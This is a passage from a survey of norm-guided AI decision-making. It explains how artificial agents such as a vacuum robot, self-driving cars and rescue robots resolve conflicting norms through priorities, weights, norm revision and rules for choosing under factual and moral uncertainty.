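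An agent that only compares plans with its stated norms avoids the explosion, because it never derives new obligations from the conflicting pair. It records one violation for moving right and one for staying. Kasenberg and Scheutz take this approach and look for the best the agent can do with the norms it has. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) takes a more cautious approach, in which two conflicting norms yield no conclusion until one is found to be stronger. That is sensible for someone analysing a legal code but dangerous for an agent that may do whatever no norm prohibits, because a rescuer with two unresolved duties would be free to let both Anne and Bob drown.

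### Putting norms in order

Grandi and colleagues first consider an agent that sets norms aside until it can meet all the rest. It could meet as many norms as possible, or at least never set one aside needlessly. Neither policy is enough, because if the agent can meet only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", both policies treat either choice as equally good.

The agent's norms are sorted into levels. The agent compares two plans on the top level and looks at the next level only if they tie. In one example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds somebody standing in its way. It can ask the person to move, which takes time, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous.

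| Norm or goal | Ask, then move | Sound horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Never do anything dangerous | Met | Met, except near the theatre |
| Never annoy anyone | Met | Violated |
| Reach the destination | Met | Met |
| Reach it without delay | Violated | Met |

On a routine delivery, the two goals rank below both norms, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, the operator can move the goals above the norm against annoyance but below the norm against danger, and the robot sounds the horn. Near the theatre, the robot asks even when the delivery is urgent, because the norm against danger still comes first. Grandi and colleagues advise against letting anyone move the goals to the top.

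This method makes choices easy to explain, since the choice between two plans always depends on a single level. It is also rigid. No number of lower-level violations can outweigh one at a higher level, and when outcomes are uncertain, even a tiny risk to the higher norm can determine the choice. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less good at handling values that an agent can satisfy to varying degrees.

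Someone has to decide how the norms are ranked. Lawyers have three traditional rules for this: priority goes to the newer norm, the norm from the higher authority, or the more specific norm. Horty's standard example of the third rule is a pair of table manners. One ought not to eat with one's fingers, but if served asparagus, one ought to eat it with one's fingers. The asparagus norm takes priority because its condition is narrower. Straßer adds a third norm, to put a napkin on one's lap, which should still apply when asparagus is served because an exception should override only the norm it conflicts with.

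Specificity does not resolve the car's conflict, because one norm applies when there is an ambulance and the other when there is a cyclist, and neither condition includes the other. A legislator could add a norm for when both are present, which would be more specific than either. The rules for choosing between norms can also disagree, for example when a newer norm is more general than an older one, and then the designer has to rank those rules.

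### Dropping or narrowing a norm

A designer who knows which norms conflict can also revise the list in advance, so that the agent doesn't have to resolve those conflicts while acting. In *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, Joyce (2020) represents the norms as points in a graph and draws a line between any two that conflict. A program colours the points so that no two conflicting norms share a colour. It then scores each colour, keeps the norms of the best one and drops the rest. The score can be the number of norms of that colour, or the number of conflicts in which one of them outranks the norm it conflicts with.

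Joyce connects this to argumentation theory, which treats conflicting norms as arguments that attack each other. An acceptable set of arguments has no attacks within it, and it counterattacks every argument that attacks a member. Joyce proves that the norms of any one colour form such a set, which guarantees that they are consistent but not that the resulting choice is good.

One of his examples is a shop worker called Andy, who must keep company information secret but must share information about a joint project with another firm. He must also answer the phone immediately and serve customers at the till. Two colours are enough for these four norms, and the program might put secrecy with the phone and sharing with the till. Suppose secrecy matters more than sharing, and the till more than the phone. Neither colour then contains both of the more important norms, although Andy could follow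 both because the two conflicts are unrelated.

Joyce tested the method on random sets of 16 norms. Keeping the largest colour preserved about as many norms as an earlier method that looks for the largest conflict-free set. A variant that adds leftover norms where they fit kept more norms when the program used a ranking, but the total importance score did not improve. His printed formulas for "newer first" and "more specific first" reverse the comparison, so they would favour older and more general norms. The error does not affect his tests, which used an arbitrary ranking.

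His more useful idea, adapted from Vasconcelos and colleagues, is to narrow a norm instead of dropping it. If an employee ought to work from 9:00 to 17:00 and ought to take a lunch break from 12:00 to 13:00, the program can change the first norm to "work from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 13:00 to 17:00". Narrowing the lunch norm instead would eliminate it, so the order still matters.

The full procedure takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of norms, or at most about a million for 100 norms. It needs so few steps because it starts with the conflicts between norms already identified. Finding which norms conflict in a given situation is PSPACE-complete.

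### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent suspend a norm temporarily but penalize it for doing so. They model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), write each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), and give it a weight. A program turns each formula into an automaton, which reads the states one at a time and tracks whether the sequence still satisfies the formula.

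At every step, the agent chooses an action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the new state as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it was, as though the step had never happened, and the agent pays the norm's weight. The violation cost of a whole sequence is

Σ *γ*ᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step *t*)

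where *γ* is the discount factor, which makes later violations count for less. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost. Without suspension, it could only maximise the probability of meeting every norm. When that probability is zero for every policy, all policies look equally good.

They tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner in a flat with two rooms. A person moves between the rooms with a probability of 0.125 per step and usually leaves messes behind. The discount factor is 0.99, and the robot has up to four norms:

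| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not interrupt people who are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot always satisfy because it has to recharge. If its battery ran out, the rooms would stay dirty forever, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suspending the norm now and then to recharge brings a smaller penalty, so the robot cleans for as long as it can and then docks.

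The second scenario has a puddle that would damage the robot but will dry up in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, and vacuuming the puddle carries a penalty of 200. The robot waits, and if the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, it goes and cleans that up.

In the third case, broken glass on the floor damages the robot if it vacuums the glass and injures the person if they walk in. The robot cannot warn them. Ignoring the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming it carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums the glass even though this damages it.

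In the fourth, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone in the other room. It needs one step to get there, and the call is still going on by then with a probability of 0.8. After the warning the person can avoid the glass, so the robot can leave it on the floor permanently. The expected cost is

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

This is less than the 200 for vacuuming. The robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

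That last choice depends heavily on the discount factor. With 0.999 instead of 0.99, the same formula gives

5 × 0.999 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.999) = 3.996 + 1,000 ≈ 1,004

Vacuuming now has a much lower penalty, and the robot damages itself to remove the glass. The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.995, although the norms and weights stay the same. The puddle scenario hardly changes, because the penalty for waiting is 2.997 instead of 2.970. The discount factor mainly affects violations that go on forever.

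Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future violations is debatable. An agent could instead add up violations over a fixed number of steps, but it would then ignore any that came later. It could also minimise the average violations per step over an endless future, but then a temporary violation, however serious, would not count.

The method also becomes slower as norms are added, because the agent has to track the state of the world and of every automaton. If each automaton has just two states, *n* norms multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. The choice to keep or suspend each norm also multiplies the number of actions by 2ⁿ. This factor is 16 for four norms and over a million for 20. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the agent might first pick out the norms likely to be relevant, though it could then overlook one that matters.

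### Penalties for emergencies

Tummala and Inclezan use weights in a planner without probabilities. They extend an existing language for norms so that each norm can carry a penalty, which applies at every step where the agent violates the norm. They illustrate this with penalties on a scale from 1 to 3: 2 points for driving past a stop sign, 3 for entering a "Do not enter" road, and 1 to 3 for speeding, depending on how far the car exceeds the limit. They expect specialists in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real figures.

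A controller puts the agent into one of two modes. In the non-emergency mode, it minimises penalties first and travel time second, and in the emergency mode it does the reverse. Some norms, such as stopping for pedestrians or a school bus, protect people directly. Violating one carries a 50-point penalty, and a separate rule rejects any plan that does so. For cases like the trolley problem, where every plan may harm someone, the controller can replace this rule with an instruction to minimise such violations before anything else.

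In one scenario, the emergency car reaches its destination in 30 units of time with 15 penalty points, after entering a forbidden road and speeding on every stretch. The non-emergency car takes a different route, waits for a school bus and arrives after 67 units with no penalties.

The emergency plan shows how much the choice depends on the scales used for penalties and time. On its last stretch, the car drives at 85 mph where the limit is 25. Driving at 65 mph would have scored the same, because the penalty stays at 3 points from 20 mph above the limit and all speeds above 55 mph count as taking 5 units of time. In another scenario, the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 85 mph and then stops for the people on it, which satisfies the norm about pedestrians but is not safe.

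Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with the earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, whose Risky mode ignores norms. In six of thirteen traffic scenarios, the new planner's emergency plans were longer because the car stopped for people. In most of the others, the two cars took the same route but often at different speeds.

In the second test domain, the agent has to get from one room to another in a nine-room building. Some doors are locked or open from one side only, and some rooms may be on fire or contaminated. The norms include using a key before a badge and not entering burning rooms without protective equipment. In one of the fourteen scenarios, the agent needed ten steps in non-emergency mode and three in emergency mode.

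| Test | Earlier planner | With penalties | After a later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 2.3–3.4 s | 0.2–0.4 s | Not reported |
| Traffic, 10 scenarios with 6 speeds | 0.6–1.8 s | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s |
| Traffic, 3 scenarios with 11 speeds | 0.6–1.2 s | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s |

The new planner is faster in the building, probably because it no longer calculates percentages of permitted acts. It is slower in traffic because it runs more rounds of optimisation to find the best speed for each stretch of road. The improvement came from skipping norms about actions that are physically impossible in the current state. Even three seconds is too long for a car that has to react to a cyclist, though it is fine for planning a route.

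In this design, people make the hardest choices in advance by setting penalties and modes. When a conflict arises, an agent could also find the plans that are not clearly worse than any other, list the norms each would violate and let a person pick. The vacuum robot could reasonably ask its owner about the glass. The car usually has no time to ask, so it still needs a selection rule.

### Whether weights are just a utility function

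An agent that minimises the total weight of its violations makes the same choices as one that maximises a utility function equal to the negative of that total. The norms therefore seem superfluous, and the agent seems to be an ordinary utility maximiser. Tummala and Inclezan call their approach utilitarian and say they would like to explore the ethics of care as an alternative.

The objection is correct about behaviour, but every part of the total still comes from a stated norm. In the case of the glass and the phone call, the robot can report that it accepted a permanent violation of the cleaning norm and a likely interruption to avoid an injury and damage to itself.

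The weights are harder to defend. Some choices hardly depend on the exact figures. For example, any weight above 1,592 for human safety would make ignoring the glass for one step worse than vacuuming it, and the actual weight, 40,000, is far higher. But the norms give no reason to set the weight for damage to the robot at 200 rather than 100, and at 100 the robot would vacuum the glass during the phone call.

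When weights are added up, enough small violations also outweigh any large one. For the vacuum robot, a floor that stays dirty forever outweighs a certain injury to a person if the discount factor is above 0.999975. On Tummala and Inclezan's scale, seventeen violations at 3 points each would outweigh one at 50, so the separate rule against harming people matters more than the 50 points.

A designer can limit this by combining both methods, with strict priority between a few levels and weights within each level. Kasenberg and Scheutz sketch this combination but settle for weights alone in their robot. The combination prevents any amount of dirt from outweighing an injury, but the designer must still compare norms within a level and decide which norms belong on the top level.

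### Conflicts with no right answer

Priorities and weights both assume that a right order exists and the designer only has to find it. Some conflicts do have an obvious answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with Plato's *Republic*, where Cephalus defines justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates replies that repaying a debt is sometimes wrong, as when a friend who lent you a weapon has gone mad and wants it back. In an example by the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could help accident victims instead. Ross calls both duties prima facie, meaning each has real moral force but another duty may outweigh it. The person's actual duty is to help the victims.

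Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Ruth Barcan Marcus describes a rescuer who can save either of two twins but not both. The two duties come from the same norm and are equally strong. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student in wartime France who felt equally bound to join the Free French forces and to stay with his mother. His duties may be too different to compare. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, Thomas Nagel argued that some conflicts may have no resolution because the sources of value behind them cannot always be compared.

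The standard argument against such dilemmas uses the same rules as the logic of explosion. If the rescuer ought to save each twin, then by aggregation the rescuer ought to save both. "Ought" implies "can", so the rescuer must be able to save both, which contradicts the description of the case. Anyone who believes in real dilemmas therefore has to reject or restrict either aggregation or the principle that "ought" implies "can". Opponents can say that neither duty is binding all things considered, but then the rescuer seems free to save neither twin. Goble discusses a common reply, that the rescuer's actual duty is to save one twin or the other.

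A norm-guided agent can reach this result without settling the philosophical question. Saving either twin violates one norm and saving neither violates two, so the agent rules out doing nothing and picks one twin, perhaps at random. The student's case is harder for an agent that uses weights, because any weights either rank one duty above the other or make them equal. Grandi and colleagues' comparison can avoid this. If both duties are on the same level, one plan is better than another only if it meets every duty the other meets and at least one more, so neither of the student's options is better than the other. The agent can report that its norms do not settle the choice, and then ask someone or choose at random.

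Whatever it chooses, the agent should keep the violation on record. A contrary-to-duty norm may then require it to apologise or make amends to the person it failed.

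## Choosing when facts or norms are uncertain

In most of the choices so far, the car knew whether a cyclist was beside it. If the space to its right is a blind spot, the car has to choose without knowing whether the ban on moving right applies.

An agent can be uncertain about the facts, such as whether there is a cyclist; about what an action will cause, such as whether the car will skid on a wet road; and about which norms are valid or apply, for example near a border between two countries. A better camera can reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the third. Farjami (2024), in *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning*, also separates uncertainty about norms from uncertainty about what outcomes are worth. Someone who knows every detail of two phones may still be unsure whether battery life matters more than the camera. In an agent that adds up weighted violations, this would be uncertainty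 about the weights.

### A cyclist in the blind spot

In the full version of Engesser and Ciabattoni's car example, the car knows that an ambulance is behind it but has no belief about whether a cyclist is there. The duty to move right has a weight of 1, and the ban on moving right when a cyclist is there has a weight of 2.

| Action | Violation if there is no cyclist | Violation if there is a cyclist | Worst case |
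|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay in place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The objective optimum depends on the cyclist. On a clear road the car should move right, and with a cyclist there it should stay. The car can't use this, because it doesn't know which column it is in. To find the subjective optimum, it goes through every state compatible with its beliefs and takes the highest violation for each action. It then picks the action for which this figure is lowest:

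choose the action *d* with the smallest value of max *violation*(*d*, *s*), over all states *s* that the agent's beliefs allow

So the car stays in place, whether or not there is a cyclist. If the road is clear, staying was the wrong choice, but the car did not reason badly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a hiker, Alice, who packs waterproofs for a day that stays dry. In one sense she decided wrongly, since she carried bulky clothes for nothing. But if rain was likely enough and she hates getting wet, she made the right decision given what she knew.

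Engesser and Ciabattoni chose the worst case because assuming the best would be unrealistic and averaging would treat all the states as equally likely, which they may not be. That is a good reason when the agent has no probabilities, but a car usually has some estimate of how often cyclists ride on a given road. Let *q* be the probability that one is there. Moving right then has an expected violation of 2*q*, and staying has a violation of 1, so a car that minimises expected violation moves right if *q* is below one half. In general, it moves right if

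*q* < (weight of the duty) / (weight of the ban)

The weights of 1 and 2 are only for illustration, and they are the reason the car would move right even with a 49 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist, which sounds reckless. A weight of 10 for the ban lowers the threshold to 10 per cent, and a weight of 1,000 lowers it to 0.1 per cent. The worst-case rule has no such threshold and keeps the car in place whenever the ban outweighs the duty, even if the chance of a cyclist is one in a million.

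The two rules also differ on whether the car should look first. Suppose it can check the blind spot without losing time, then stay if it finds a cyclist (a violation of 1) or move right if it doesn't (a violation of 0). The expected violation is then *q*. If *q* is one half, checking reduces the expected violation from 1 to 0.5. But the worst case is still 1, the same as for staying without looking, so the worst-case rule gives the car no reason to look. A designer who uses that rule needs to break ties by expected violation or add a duty to look.

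### Norms about what the agent believes

The two optima can differ because the car may be unable to check whether a norm's conditions hold. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic can also express norms about beliefs. B*c* means that the car believes there is a cyclist, and B̂*c* means that it does not believe there is none. The prohibition F(*r*|B*c*) applies only if the car believes there is a cyclist, while F(*r*|B̂*c*) also applies if it just considers one possible.

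They use these operators to reword both norms, each now with a weight of 1:

- O(*r*|B*e* ∧ ¬B̂*c*): move right if you believe an ambulance is coming and do not consider a cyclist possible.
- F(*r*|B̂*c*): do not move right if you consider a cyclist possible.

The car can't rule out a cyclist in its blind spot, so the ban applies and the duty doesn't. Moving right has a violation of 1 and staying has a violation of 0, whatever is actually there. The conditions for the ban and the duty exclude each other, so the two norms can never conflict and don't need to be ranked.

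Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two optima coincide if the problem is local and truthful. A problem is local if the condition of every norm concerns only the agent's own beliefs, and the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm is valid and whether what it requires or forbids is the case, except where the agent decides that itself. A problem is truthful if all the agent's beliefs about facts outside its control are correct. The proof works because they assume that the agent always knows what it believes. The agent can therefore tell which conditions hold, and its beliefs about the other relevant facts outside its control are definite and correct.

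The rewording makes the objective optimum agree with the subjective one by requiring less of the car. A car that stayed in place on a clear road violated its duty under the original norms but complies with the reworded ones. The car has no more information than before, and the ambulance still has to wait.

This also lets a car avoid violations by staying ignorant. A car with no belief about cyclists still counts as truthful. If it has no sensor on its right side, it can never rule out a cyclist, so it never has a duty to move and never records a violation. A separate duty to look would prevent this. A false belief is worse, because a car that wrongly believes the road is clear can move right and hit a cyclist without violating either of the reworded norms.

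There is still a good case for wording norms in terms of the agent's beliefs, because a norm can guide an agent only if the agent can tell whether it applies. The designer could have the agent choose by the belief-based norms, then use the original norms to review the choice. The review would show that the ambulance had to wait even though the road was clear, and somebody could fit a better sensor.

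This logic also treats belief as all or nothing, which is a problem because image recognition software hardly ever reports a probability of exactly zero. If "possible" means any probability above zero, the car will almost never make way for an ambulance. So the designer has to pick a probability below which the car rules out a cyclist. As with the expected-violation threshold, a sensible choice depends on how serious the two violations are.

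### Handing the choice to a standard solver

An agent with many norms and many possible decisions needs an efficient way to find the best decision. For local problems, Engesser and Ciabattoni translate the choice into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem. A MaxSAT solver sets the variables in a list of logical clauses to true or false. It must make all the hard clauses true while minimising the total weight of the soft clauses that are false.

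The translation has four steps:

1. For each norm, write down the condition under which the agent violates it.
2. Replace everything that the agent's beliefs settle with "true" or "false", so that only its own decisions remain as variables.
3. Add a variable *z* for each norm, with hard clauses that make *z* true exactly when the agent violates that norm.
4. Add the soft clause ¬*z* with the norm's weight.

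In the reworded example, the car violates the duty if the duty is valid, B*e* is true, and B̂*c* and *r* are both false. Because B̂*c* is true, the solver must set the duty's *z* to false. The car violates the ban if the ban is valid and B̂*c* and *r* are both true. The ban is valid and B̂*c* is true, so the ban's *z* must equal *r*. If the solver sets *r* to false, both soft clauses are true and the total is 0. If it sets *r* to true, the second soft clause is false and the total is 1. The total is lower when *r* is false, so the car stays in place.

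The translation takes polynomial time, and the solver's best answers correspond exactly to the subjectively optimal decisions. MaxSAT is NP-hard, so a large problem can still take very long, although the solvers are mature. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation or measured how well it scales. They also leave non-local norms for later work, because with these the agent may have to compare many possible states for each decision.

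The translation also does little to predict the outcomes of actions, because every fact in it is either fixed in advance or set by the agent's decision. A designer who wants a norm such as "let the ambulance pass" has to treat the ambulance's passing as one of the agent's decisions and add a constraint that links it to moving right.

### When the result of an action is uncertain

A car that can observe the whole road may still be unable to predict the results of its actions with certainty. In the earlier wet-road example, the ambulance got past within two steps with a probability of 0.74 if the car tried to move right and 0.36 if it stayed in the middle. Suppose the only norm, with a weight of 1, is to let the ambulance pass within two steps.

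| Rule | Try to move right | Stay in the middle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected violation | 0.26 | 0.64 | Move right |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | None, since they tie |
| At least a 70 per cent chance of compliance | Passes | Fails | Move right |
| At least an 80 per cent chance of compliance | Fails | Fails | None, since both fail |

The worst-case rule does not help here because either action could fail. This is common when results are uncertain, since almost any action can go wrong. A probability threshold works only if the designer sets it low enough for some action to reach, and the agent needs a second rule for when none does.

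*From Actions to Obligations* builds expected value into the meaning of "ought". Its deontic action model logic gives every possible world a number for how desirable it is. The agent simulates each action, finds the worlds that it could not rule out afterwards and averages their numbers:

*E*(*a*) = (*f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ)) / *n*

An agent ought to take action *a*, given a condition, if the condition holds after *a* and no other available action has a higher average value of *f*. If the agent's norms are weighted, the value of *f* for a world could be a fixed number minus the total weight of the violations in that world.

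The main example is the miners' puzzle, which Kolodny and MacFarlane published in 2010. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and a rescuer does not know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuer has enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one kills them all. If the rescuer blocks neither, the water spreads over both shafts and only the lowest miner drowns.

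| Action | Saved if they are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

So the rescuer ought to block neither shaft. This is the subjective optimum, but the rescuer knows it is not the objective optimum, since blocking the correct shaft would save everybody. An agent that tried to guess the objective optimum would needlessly risk ten lives.

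The logic treats all worlds as equally likely, and adding probabilities is left for future work. If the rescuer were 95 per cent sure that the miners were in shaft A, blocking it would save 9.5 on average, which is better than 9. Treating worlds equally also makes the answer depend on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. If the model distinguishes ten positions in shaft A and only one in shaft B, the miners are in A in ten of the eleven worlds. Blocking A then saves about 9.1 on average, so the rescuer ought to block it, although nobody has learned anything about where the miners are.

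In a second example, the same calculation yields a duty to inform. Alice has to give a patient one of two drugs. The first almost always works unless the patient has a certain allergy, in which case it never does. The second works 40 per cent of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second 40, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If she tells Alice, the first drug's value drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second. Bethany therefore ought to tell her. In this case, better information makes the subjective optimum match the objective one, and it helps the patient.

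### Risk under strict priority

Violations also differ in severity, so an agent may have to choose between a likely minor accident and an unlikely serious one. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of such a choice, in which a self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second and a group of pedestrians is on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and this is more likely if the car slows down, because pedestrians may think it is letting them cross. The paper measures severity as the square of the car's speed at collision.

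| Plan | Chance of a collision | Severity | Expected severity | Average over the worst 1% of cases | Average over the worst 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at the same speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Brake gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake hard and stop | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move 1 metre out of the lane | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Braking gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going does, but slightly less severe. Its expected severity is therefore worse, though its worst case is better, at 175 against 225 for keeping going. The last two columns give a compromise between these measures called conditional value at risk, which is the average severity over a chosen share of the worst cases. Keeping going looks better over the worst 1 per cent of cases but worse over the worst 0.1 per cent.

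The car must also stay in its lane, keep traffic flowing and keep its passengers comfortable. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over staying in the lane, which has strict priority over the other two, so a lower norm only breaks ties. Braking hard and leaving the lane both eliminate the risk of a collision, so they beat the other two plans. Braking hard then wins because it keeps the car in its lane. The car would therefore make an emergency stop whenever it approached people on a pavement.

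A smaller risk would not change this. If the chance of a collision were one in a billion, the expected severity of continuing would be 0.000000225, still more than zero. On a real road, every plan carries some risk, and two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk. The top norm would therefore decide nearly every choice, and the other norms would have almost no effect.

Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each norm a threshold and count only the risk above it:

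counted risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All plans below the threshold then tie on that norm, so the choice between them can depend on the lower-ranked norms. If the threshold allows a collision probability of up to 0.001, the car keeps its speed, which violates none of the other norms. If the threshold applies to worst-case severity and allows 175 but not 225, the car brakes gently. If the car may take no risk of a collision but may deviate from its lane by one metre, it moves over. Each of the four plans is best under some setting, so Wongpiromsarn concludes that no plan is universally best.

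The thresholds at least make the decision visible to a regulator. A regulator could specify the norms and their order for judging events afterwards, and a manufacturer could add a risk measure and threshold to each norm for planning. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting comparison is never circular, with plan A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

But a threshold ignores differences that matter, treating a plan with a collision probability of 0.0009 as no worse than one with 0.0001. Small risks also add up over many trips. A car that accepts a risk of 0.001 each time it passes a group of pedestrians has a 63 per cent chance of hitting somebody over a thousand such encounters. The designer should therefore derive the threshold from the risk that is acceptable over the car's whole life. Thresholds also have a practical limitation, because existing planning algorithms for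 such ranked norms work only with expected violations that add up along the route.

### When the agent does not know which norms are valid

The easiest case is uncertainty about a single norm in a system the agent otherwise knows. For example, the car may be unsure whether a temporary ban on using the right-hand lane is still in force. It can multiply the ban's weight by the probability that the ban is in force, just as it did with the probability of a cyclist, because one designer set all the weights on the same scale.

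Some agents use simpler rules. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents assign a probability to each possible norm, then either comply with every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold or pick norms at random according to their probabilities. Picking at random helps them explore while they are very unsure. The threshold gives steadier behaviour but doesn't account for how serious each norm is. With a threshold of one half, an agent ignores a norm that is 40 per cent likely to be valid, even if violating it would be disastrous.

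Choosing between rival systems of norms is harder. Philosophers discuss this as moral uncertainty, where the rivals are theories such as utilitarianism. The same decision rules apply to a car near a border that cannot determine which country's traffic code is in force. Its credence, or degree of confidence, is 0.6 in code A and 0.4 in code B. Code A requires the car to move right for the ambulance, with a penalty of 1 if it doesn't. Code B forbids it to enter the right-hand lane for any reason, with a penalty of 10 if it does.

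| Action | Cost under code A (0.6) | Cost under code B (0.4) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Stay in place | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Under the favourite-theory rule, an agent follows the theory in which it has the most credence, so the car follows code A and moves right. The rule is simple, and Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people do much the same when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and act accordingly. But the rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. The car would move right even if doing so were the worst possible offence under code B.

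The rule also depends on how the agent counts theories. Suppose code A exists in two editions, and the car has a credence of 0.3 in each. Code B is now the favourite, although the car is still 60 per cent confident that it ought to move right. Gustafsson replies that an agent should count two theories as one if it is certain that they will never disagree in a situation it will face. That helps if the editions differ only in wording, but not if they disagree on a parking question the car may face.

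The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how good an option is according to a given theory. Here it is the violation cost with a minus sign. The car stays in place because the expected violation cost of staying is 0.6, compared with 4 for moving right. It would move right only if the credence in code B were below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

This rule has the opposite fault, since a theory with very high stakes can dominate the choice even if the agent hardly believes it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms in a burning building. The robot sees one collapsed person through an open door on the right, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind a closed door on the left. Its utilitarian theory favours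 the left room, where it can expect to save two people. Its deontological theory treats saving a person in plain view as a nearly absolute duty.

| Room | Utilitarian theory (0.99) | Deontological theory (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, as the theory with 1 per cent credence recommends. Szabo and colleagues prove that this can happen at any credence above zero if the stakes are high enough. This is much like the problem with strict priority, where a tiny risk to the top norm outweighed everything else.

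They propose two alternatives. The first discards the most extreme evaluations of each option, up to a fixed share of the total credence, before taking the average. With a share of 10 per cent, the robot discards the deontological theory and goes left. In the border example, the same share would not change the car's choice, because code B has a credence of 40 per cent. The second alternative takes the median evaluation, which no low-credence theory can dominate in this way. It also sends the robot left. But once one theory has a credence above one half, the median depends on that theory alone, so the car would move right, as it does under the favourite-theory rule. Szabo and colleagues accept that a rule can become less fanatical only by becoming less sensitive to the stakes, and suggest looking for a compromise.

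### Voting and bargaining

An agent could also let its theories vote, with each vote weighted by the agent's credence in that theory. Code A then wins by 0.6 to 0.4 and the car moves right. With three or more options, Arrow's theorem applies, and *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) explains the consequence for agents of this kind. It seems reasonable to require that an option every theory prefers should win, and that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third. But any deterministic voting system that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, in which a single theory always determines the result. The designer has to give up one of the conditions or let the agent choose partly at random.

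Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that voting ignores how much better one option is than another, even when the theories specify this. They instead model the theories as parties to a negotiation. Each theory has a disagreement value, which is the value it assigns to the outcome if negotiation fails. For each option, the agent takes each theory's gain over its disagreement value, raises it to the power of the agent's credence in that theory, and multiplies the results. It picks the option with the highest product.

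Say that the car can also choose at random and moves right with probability *x*. If the disagreement value for each code is its worst outcome, code A gains *x* and code B gains 10(1 − *x*). The car maximises

*x*^0.6 × (10(1 − *x*))^0.4

The maximum is at *x* = 0.6, so the car should move right with a probability of 60 per cent. The 10 only multiplies the whole expression by a constant, so it does not affect the answer. Bargaining therefore needs no common scale for the two codes, but in this case it is also as insensitive to the stakes as a vote.

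Bargaining works better when there is a compromise. Suppose the car could edge slightly to the right, an option that scores 0.7 under each code on a scale from that code's worst option (0) to its best (1). The product for this option is 0.7, compared with about 0.51 for the lottery, so the car edges right. It would do the same for any credence in code A between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent with something divisible can also split it between the theories. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor unsure which of two moral theories is right, when they differ only about charity. One proposal is that she give 60 per cent of her donations to global health and the rest to the other cause. A car cannot divide a single manoeuvre, and other drivers would not want it to decide by lottery.

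The bargaining rule's weak point is the disagreement value. No negotiation actually takes place between moral theories, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed, and different assumptions about this lead to different choices. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the approach inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the later published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they say it is an open question which is better.

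### Whether costs under rival norms can be compared

Expected choiceworthiness compares costs across codes, and that comparison may be meaningless. The costs of 1 and 10 come from different codes, and neither code defines how its units relate to the other's. If the legislators behind code B had divided all their numbers by 100, every ranking and trade-off within that code would be the same. But the cost of moving right would now be 0.1 and its expected cost 0.04, so the car would move right instead of staying. Gustafsson compares the problem to exchange rates between currencies. An agent can partly believe two theories without being committed to any particular rate between their units.

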